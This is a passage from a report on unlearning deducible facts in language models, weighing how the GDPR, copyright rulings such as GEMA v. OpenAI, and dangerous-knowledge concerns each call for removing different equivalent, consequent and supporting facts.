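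Part of the cut's advantage also comes from training on more examples. When the researchers enlarged Qwen's target-only forget set to 236 examples, its forgetting score with NPO and retain training rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about halfway to the cut's 0.883. Across the five methods tested, the larger forget set accounted for between a third and three quarters of the gain, and the cut always damaged local knowledge more than the target-only set of the same size.

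An average over paths is also a poor indicator of whether any particular fact is safe, since a target that loses nine of its ten supporting paths scores at least 0.9 but can still be deduced from the tenth.

Forgetting became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The score for SimNPO, a variant of NPO, fell from almost 1 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search found a smaller share of the supporting paths for the added targets, which had fewer paths. If so, better searching would help, but a company with thousands of deletion requests would have far more targets than this experiment tested.

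The result also depends on how the developer adjusts the weights. With a LoRA add-on, using NPO and retain training to remove only the targets gave Qwen a score of −0.377, which means the supporting paths became stronger on average. The cut raised the score only to −0.051.

### Deleting true facts about other people

The local-knowledge score excludes every supporting fact, including those the cut removes on purpose. Gemma's 0.844 therefore doesn't reflect the loss of 132 true facts (about 1.3 per target) that nobody asked the model to forget. Losing such facts about a novel harms no one, but Camila's request also affects Wyatt. The smallest cut keeps the facts about her marriage and daughter but deletes the ones identifying Wyatt's father and sister, neither of which mentions her.

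Xavier could reasonably complain if a model still identifies him as Ivy's father but no longer as Wyatt's. The model may also replace the lost fact with a false one, and a wrong name for Wyatt's father might do more harm than the right one. Yang and colleagues leave such hallucinations to future work.

The best reply is that if the model must not contain enough information to deduce who Camila's child is, some true facts must be removed, and removing two is better than removing five. A developer who considers that too great a loss can leave the supporting facts in place and filter the model's answers, but anyone with access to the weights can still extract the facts.

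Using the model's confidence to decide which facts to sacrifice is harder to defend. Confidence is a crude guide to a fact's value, and relying on it puts little-known people at a disadvantage. Models tend to be less confident in facts about them, so this method will tend to delete those facts and keep facts about celebrities.

Confidence also varies too little to capture large differences in how valuable facts are. DUMIC considers only facts that the model knows fairly well. If its uncertainty limit is 1 bit, the highest that Wang and colleagues tabulate, every fact it considers has a confidence above 0.5. No fact can then have more than twice the weight of another, so the method mostly minimises the number of facts removed.

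A developer could assign different costs without changing the algorithm. Suppose a fact that involves Camila costs 1 and a fact only about other people costs 3. Removing Wyatt's father and sister then costs 6, while removing Camila's marriage and her daughter Ivy costs 2. The lowest-cost cut would remove both facts about Camila, though she might not want the model to forget that she is married or has a daughter.

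## Do privacy, copyright and dangerous knowledge call for different standards?

Privacy, copyright and safety call for different standards because they guard against different harms. Privacy law covers information about a person, which includes many consequences of the target fact and some of its supporting facts. Copyright covers an author's expression, so a model may generally keep the facts in a book and whatever follows from them. For dangerous knowledge, the supporting facts matter most because people can combine individually harmless facts to do harm, though many of those facts are ordinary science.

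### Information about a person

If Camila Flores asked a European company to make its model forget who her child is, she would rely on Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). It entitles a person to the erasure of "personal data concerning him or her" on several grounds, such as unlawful use of the data. The exceptions include freedom of expression, public health and historical research, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

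Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Unlearning tests usually start from a triple, but this definition starts from a person, which settles some cases where logic alone doesn't determine what else to delete. "Camila's child was born in Oregon" is information about Camila, so she can ask for its erasure whether the model deduced it or read it. A rule that removes only unsupported consequences would keep this fact if the model had a second source for it. Under Article 17, that source is also data about her that she can ask to have erased. The fact that Oregon is in the United States isn't about her or anyone else, so it can stay.

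Equivalent statements of a fact clearly count as well. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that a model's weights may have "absorbed" personal data from the training text. A statement that Camila is someone's mother therefore gives the same information about her when it is reversed or translated into Hindi.

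The EDPB adds that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate, because the model inferred it statistically. So a company can't dismiss Camila's complaint just by showing that its model guessed, even though researchers have to tell recall from a lucky guess to judge an unlearning method.

The opinion also explains when a model counts as anonymous, which would put it outside the GDPR. The chance of extracting personal data about people in the training data, or of getting it through questions, "intentionally or not", must be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account what else that person may know and how much time and money it would take to find out more.

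This is a practical approach, since nobody can foresee everything a user might know. Camila's wedding announcement would probably count, because anyone could find it in a few minutes, but the hint in Dwork's proof wouldn't, because only someone who already knew the secret could write it. Still, "reasonably likely" leaves a lot to a regulator's judgement, and what counts will change as search tools improve.

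The GDPR applies to a model that fails the test, but failing doesn't automatically make the model illegal. Regulators decide case by case what the company must do. The EDPB suggests, as one possible safeguard, letting people report that a model repeats their data so that the company can try to make the model unlearn it. If the company trained the model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase some or all of the training data, or even the model. The regulator has to consider whether the order is proportionate and may consider whether it is technically and financially feasible.

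### When one fact reveals another

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union came close to requiring protection for supporting facts. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and that the authorities published the declarations online. A partner's name usually shows whether the partner is a man or a woman, so a reader can deduce the declarant's sexual orientation.

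The GDPR gives extra protection to data about sexual orientation, health, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects. According to Crowell & Moring's *Processing of Personal Data That May Indirectly Reveal Sensitive Information* (2022), the court held that data that can indirectly reveal such facts need the same protection. In this report's terms, the partner's name is a supporting fact, and the court gave it the same protection as the target fact.

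The court also considered the law's requirement that the authorities publish every transaction above €3,000. Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data* reports that the court found this disproportionate because the transactions together would give any internet user a detailed picture of someone's private life.

The ruling helps Camila less than it first seems to. Being somebody's mother isn't one of the specially protected subjects. The partner's name was also part of the declarant's own record, whereas the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father doesn't mention Camila. And the court objected to the authority publishing the information, not to it having the information. Addleshaw Goddard notes that collecting and checking the declarations would have been enough.

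The case for removing supporting facts is much stronger when the target is something like a diagnosis. Suppose a man's illness has been removed from a model, but the model still outputs the specialist clinic he attends and the drug he takes. By the court's reasoning, those two facts are themselves health data, so he could ask for their erasure directly, without anyone first computing a minimal deep unlearning set.

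### Searches on a name

The same court had earlier set a much narrower standard for search engines. When people searched for Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, Google linked to a 1998 newspaper notice that implied he had been in financial trouble. The CJEU's press release, *An internet search engine operator is responsible for the processing* (2014), and the European Audiovisual Observatory's account both tie the duty to remove a link to searches on a person's name. The newspaper could leave the notice online, and other search terms could still lead to it.

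This rule would give odd results if applied to a language model. The model would have to stop answering "Who is Camila Flores's child?" and "Where was Camila Flores's child born?" because both contain her name. It could still answer "Who is Wyatt Ross's mother?", which contains only Wyatt's name, unless he made a request too. The rule would therefore cover a consequence of the fact but miss an equivalent, and it would do nothing about supporting facts.

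But there is a reason for the rule. A search on a name gathers scattered facts into a profile, which causes a harm that the separate pages don't. The rule also leaves the newspaper free to publish. For a true but old and mildly embarrassing fact, stopping the model from answering questions that name the person may be a fair compromise. It would be reckless for the address of someone in hiding, because an attacker could easily ask about "Xavier's wife" instead of using her name.

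An output filter, which checks a model's answers before the user sees them, could apply a rule about names without any unlearning. The European Data Protection Board lists such filters among the measures a company can take, but its test for anonymity also covers direct access to the model, which bypasses any filter.

### Facts about more than one person

The fact that Camila is married to Xavier is information about both of them, so either can ask for its erasure. The fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father is information about Xavier and Wyatt. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the CJEU held that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Xavier's fatherhood could therefore also count as information about Camila, because together with the marriage it reveals who her child is.

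If regulators accepted that argument for every clue, almost any fact could become somebody's personal data. The address of the oldest bakery in Salem would become Camila's personal data once a neighbour wrote that she lived two doors away. Regulators would have to draw a line, probably based on how directly the fact points to her and how easily someone could find the other facts that link it to her.

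The law gives the developer a reason to choose between the two supporting facts, which logic could not. Camila has a clear right to ask the developer to erase the fact of her marriage, but her right to ask the same for Xavier's fatherhood is doubtful at best, so the developer should start with the marriage. A method like DUMIC, which removes the facts the model is least confident about, could make the opposite choice. The developer can also ask Camila whether she would accept losing the fact of her marriage, but it usually cannot ask Xavier, who may not know about her request.

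Xavier's own position is weak because the GDPR lets him have data about himself erased or corrected but gives him no general right to make a company keep it. He would have a stronger complaint if the unlearned model named another man as Wyatt's father, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A developer who removes supporting facts therefore has to check what the model outputs in their place.

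### What may change in the EU

One of the GDPR changes that the European Commission proposed in its November 2025 Digital Omnibus package would require a company that finds sensitive data in its training data or model to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to protect the data "from being used to produce outputs" and from disclosure. CED (2026), a document by the Council of European Dentists, reproduces the proposed wording.

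Taken literally, the second option requires more than superficial unlearning. If a model has been trained not to state a man's diagnosis but still relies on it to answer a question about his life expectancy, it has used the diagnosis to produce an output. The wording doesn't obviously cover a user who deduces the diagnosis from other facts, unless those facts also count as sensitive data, as they might after the Lithuanian case.

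The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, wanted stricter conditions. Its draft allowed a company to avoid erasure only if erasure was impossible or manifestly disproportionate, and required the company to check regularly that its safeguards worked, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), a mid-year blog post by a privacy professional. The post adds that there is still little guidance on how to erase data from a trained model.

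The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). A narrower definition could have excluded some of the indirect clues discussed above. Nothing had become law by then, and negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position.

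The privacy campaign group noyb strongly opposes another part of the Council's text, which it argues would make using personal data in the context of AI lawful almost automatically (*AI*, 2026). If noyb is right, fewer people could get their data erased on the ground that a company had used it unlawfully. They would still have the GDPR's right to object, but ztfr.eu considers that right largely theoretical once a model has learned the data.

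### Facts and expression

Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled that a publisher could copy names and telephone numbers from another company's directory. The court reasoned that nobody creates a fact by reporting it and that listing people alphabetically takes no creativity. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement and the 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty protect expressions but not ideas. The EU's Court of Justice relied on the same distinction in 2018, when it ruled that copyright couldn't protect the taste of a cheese.

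Suppose a publisher asks a developer to make a model forget a biography of Tom Cruise. The model has to lose the biographer's sentences, but it can keep the fact that Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, and everything that follows from it. Removing those consequences would give the publisher control over facts it doesn't own. It would be even harder to justify removing facts from other books because someone could use them to work out what the biography says.

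Unlearning for copyright has to distinguish restatements of a fact from versions of a protected text. "Cruise was born in Syracuse" and "Syracuse is Cruise's birthplace" state the same fact, and anyone may use either sentence. But authors also control translations and adaptations of their text, so a model that can't recite a novel in English but can recite the French translation hasn't forgotten enough. A close paraphrase of a whole chapter could infringe too. Courts have no formula for how close is too close, so they compare the two texts.

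The line between facts and expression is less clear in fiction, because authors invent the facts in their stories. In 1998, a US appeals court ruled against a quiz book with 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The publisher argued that the book only reported facts, but the court held that the show's writers had created those facts, so copying them meant copying expression. In 2008, a court in New York stopped the publication of a Harry Potter encyclopedia, chiefly because it copied so much of J. K. Rowling's wording, but said that authors have no right to prevent reference guides in general.

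Many unlearning tests use facts about Harry Potter, but these rulings suggest that copyright rarely requires a model to forget individual facts. Any review might mention which school Voldemort attended. A model that could reproduce most of the books' invented world in detail would be closer to the quiz book. The amount reproduced matters for copyright, whereas a single answer can violate someone's privacy. DUMIC also removed supporting facts about the books, which is well beyond what Rowling could demand.

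European law has a further exception for collections of facts. A 1996 directive lets the maker of a database prevent others from extracting a substantial part of it if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. A model that has memorised most of a commercial database could therefore be a legal problem even though each entry is free to use.

Copyright also depends on copying, since an author who independently writes the same line as another does not infringe. The retrained reference is therefore a better standard for copyright than for privacy. If a model trained without the biography still produces one of its sentences, the sentence must have come from another source or arisen by chance. That source may be an unauthorised copy or a page of quotations, so the forget set has to include those too.

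### Does a model contain a copy?

Whether a developer must remove memorised text or can just block it depends on whether the model itself counts as a copy. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled that it does. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

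OpenAI's models store the lyrics only as probabilities spread over many weights. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered this irrelevant because the models could still produce recognisable lyrics. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the court ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics or store them on any infrastructure in Germany.

If the ruling stands, an output filter won't be enough in Germany, because the copy would remain in the weights. The developer would have to remove the lyrics from the model, get a licence or keep the model off German servers. But the court relied on the models' responses to simple requests to infer that they contained the lyrics. It is less clear how the ruling would apply to an unlearned model that produced the lyrics only after hundreds of random samples, or only after someone had stored its weights at lower precision, which can bring back apparently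 forgotten answers.

GEMA also claimed that ChatGPT violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, but the court rejected this claim, according to Taylor Wessing. If a model invents new lines after unlearning, it may therefore do less legal harm to a songwriter than it would do to Xavier by inventing a new father for Wyatt.

Wyczik criticises the ruling in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, arguing that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to incidental memorisation and undermined the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets developers analyse works automatically. The High Court in London had reached a different conclusion a week before the Munich decision, holding in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs it was trained on. The facts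 differed, since GEMA had shown nearly verbatim outputs in the Munich case.

The German case is not final, as OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the first court mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the CJEU is to clarify some of the same questions.

GEMA won a second case in the same court on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno, over six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". According to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026), GEMA alleged that Suno's versions were barely distinguishable from the originals. Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted having used "Forever Young" during development. The German music site laut.de adds in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the court also forbade Suno to train its model on the songs without permission,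 and that this ruling isn't final either.

### Harmless facts that combine

Dangerous knowledge is a concern because of what someone could do with it, and facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. US rules on official secrets have long covered such combinations. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something that the separate items don't and that meets the normal standard for secrecy.

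A navy's food orders, fuel deliveries and cancelled holidays might each be harmless, for example, but together show when a ship will sail. If s₁ to sₙ are the items and t is the secret, then

t ∈ Cn({s₁, …, sₙ}), but t ∉ Cn({sᵢ}) for every single i

This resembles the case of a model that has forgotten a fact but still holds the facts that support it, except that here the supporting facts may make the conclusion only likely. The rule on secrets restricts the compilation but not the individual items. That works for a report an official can lock in a safe, but not for a language model, because anyone who can question the model about the separate items can put the report together again. The developer has to remove some of the items or stop the model from combining them.

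A compilation is hard to keep secret when its parts are public. In 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The author said he had pieced the article together from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge blocked it, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information from someone else.

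Li and colleagues' WMDP benchmark has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Publishing a test of truly dangerous facts would itself have been dangerous, so the researchers wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to those facts, resembles them or forms part of them. In this report's terms, they tested supporting facts and close neighbours, and a low score was meant to indicate that a model had also lost the dangerous target facts.

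That approach can also remove useful knowledge, since much of what someone needs to know to make a weapon is also needed to make a vaccine. The model in Li and colleagues' experiment did worse on the questions it was meant to fail, but it also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. That loss would affect students and doctors, and an attacker could still find the same material in a textbook.

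Developers could instead remove the supporting facts that are hardest to find elsewhere, such as unpublished practical details or the results of a few specialised experiments, and leave general science in place. DUMIC uses a different rule. The harm from removing a fact would depend on how many people need it for legitimate purposes, and the benefit would depend on how hard it is to obtain without the model. An expert in the field would have to estimate both.

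Laboratories increasingly try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers out of the data for gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. That month, Anthropic reported that a similar filter had lowered a model's score on questions about weapons of these kinds by a third of the gap between its original score and random guessing, without a clear loss of other abilities. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments brought scores on the harder biology questions down to chance.

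Partial forgetting can be more useful here than it is for privacy. A single correct answer reveals who Camila's child is. A long technical procedure fails if any step goes wrong. Suppose it has ten steps and a model gives correct help with each one 95% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If unlearning lowers the rate for each step to 60%, the chance of getting everything right falls to

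0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that the user can't notice and correct mistakes, and that the model is the user's only source. If the user can reliably learn five of the steps from books, only the other five depend on the model, and the chance rises to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. An assistant that can search the web might find those five steps for the user.

Unlearning should remove every equivalent of a dangerous fact, because an attacker will try other languages, code names and indirect descriptions. Most of the fact's consequences can stay. For example, removing a method for making a virus more contagious doesn't require removing the fact that such a virus would overwhelm hospitals. But consequences from which an expert could work out the method should also be removed, and again it takes an expert to recognise them.

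### One model for every request

The table shows what each purpose would require if a developer could consider it separately.

| Purpose | Equivalents | Consequences | Supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Remove in every wording and language | Remove those that are information about the person | Remove those about the person, and those that reveal sensitive data; weigh the rest against other people's interests |
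| Copyright | Remove translations and close paraphrases of the text; keep facts in new words | Keep | Keep, but remove other copies of the text |
| Dangerous knowledge | Remove in every wording and language | Keep most, except those that lead back to the target | Remove the specialised and hard-to-find ones; keep ordinary science |

However, a developer usually can't consider each purpose separately, because everyone uses the same model. Information removed for one request is gone for all users, so a virologist loses what a safety team removed. Anyone can also use the facts that remain to deduce others. One could conclude that separate standards are pointless and that a developer should apply the strictest one to everything.

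The three standards are compatible, at least as rules about what to remove. A developer can satisfy all of them by removing everything that any of them requires it to remove. For example, copyright allows a developer to keep the facts from Camila's published memoir in a model but doesn't require it to, so if she asks for their erasure under the GDPR, the developer can remove them without wronging her publisher.

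Separate standards change how many facts are deleted. On Gemma, DUMIC's smallest cuts removed about 1.3 extra facts per target. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests, and in 1,000 of them a successful deduction could seriously harm someone. If the company removes supporting facts only for those 1,000, and the cuts don't overlap, it deletes about 1,300 extra facts. If it does so for every request, it deletes about 13,000, most of them true and many about people who made no request. Forgetting also worked less well in that experiment as the number of targets grew, so unnecessary removals could weaken protection for the people who need it.

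A single document can call for all three standards. An article about a laboratory accident might name an infected worker, belong to a publisher and describe how to grow a virus. The developer would remove the worker's name and other identifying details, the publisher's sentences and any specialised method. The model could still keep the fact that the accident happened and what other laboratories learned from it.

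Developers can also treat users differently without training several models. A filter could apply a rule about names only in Europe, or let vetted biologists see answers that it blocks for everyone else. But once people can download the weights, they can run the model without the filter, so anything that has to stay secret from some users must be missing from the model itself.
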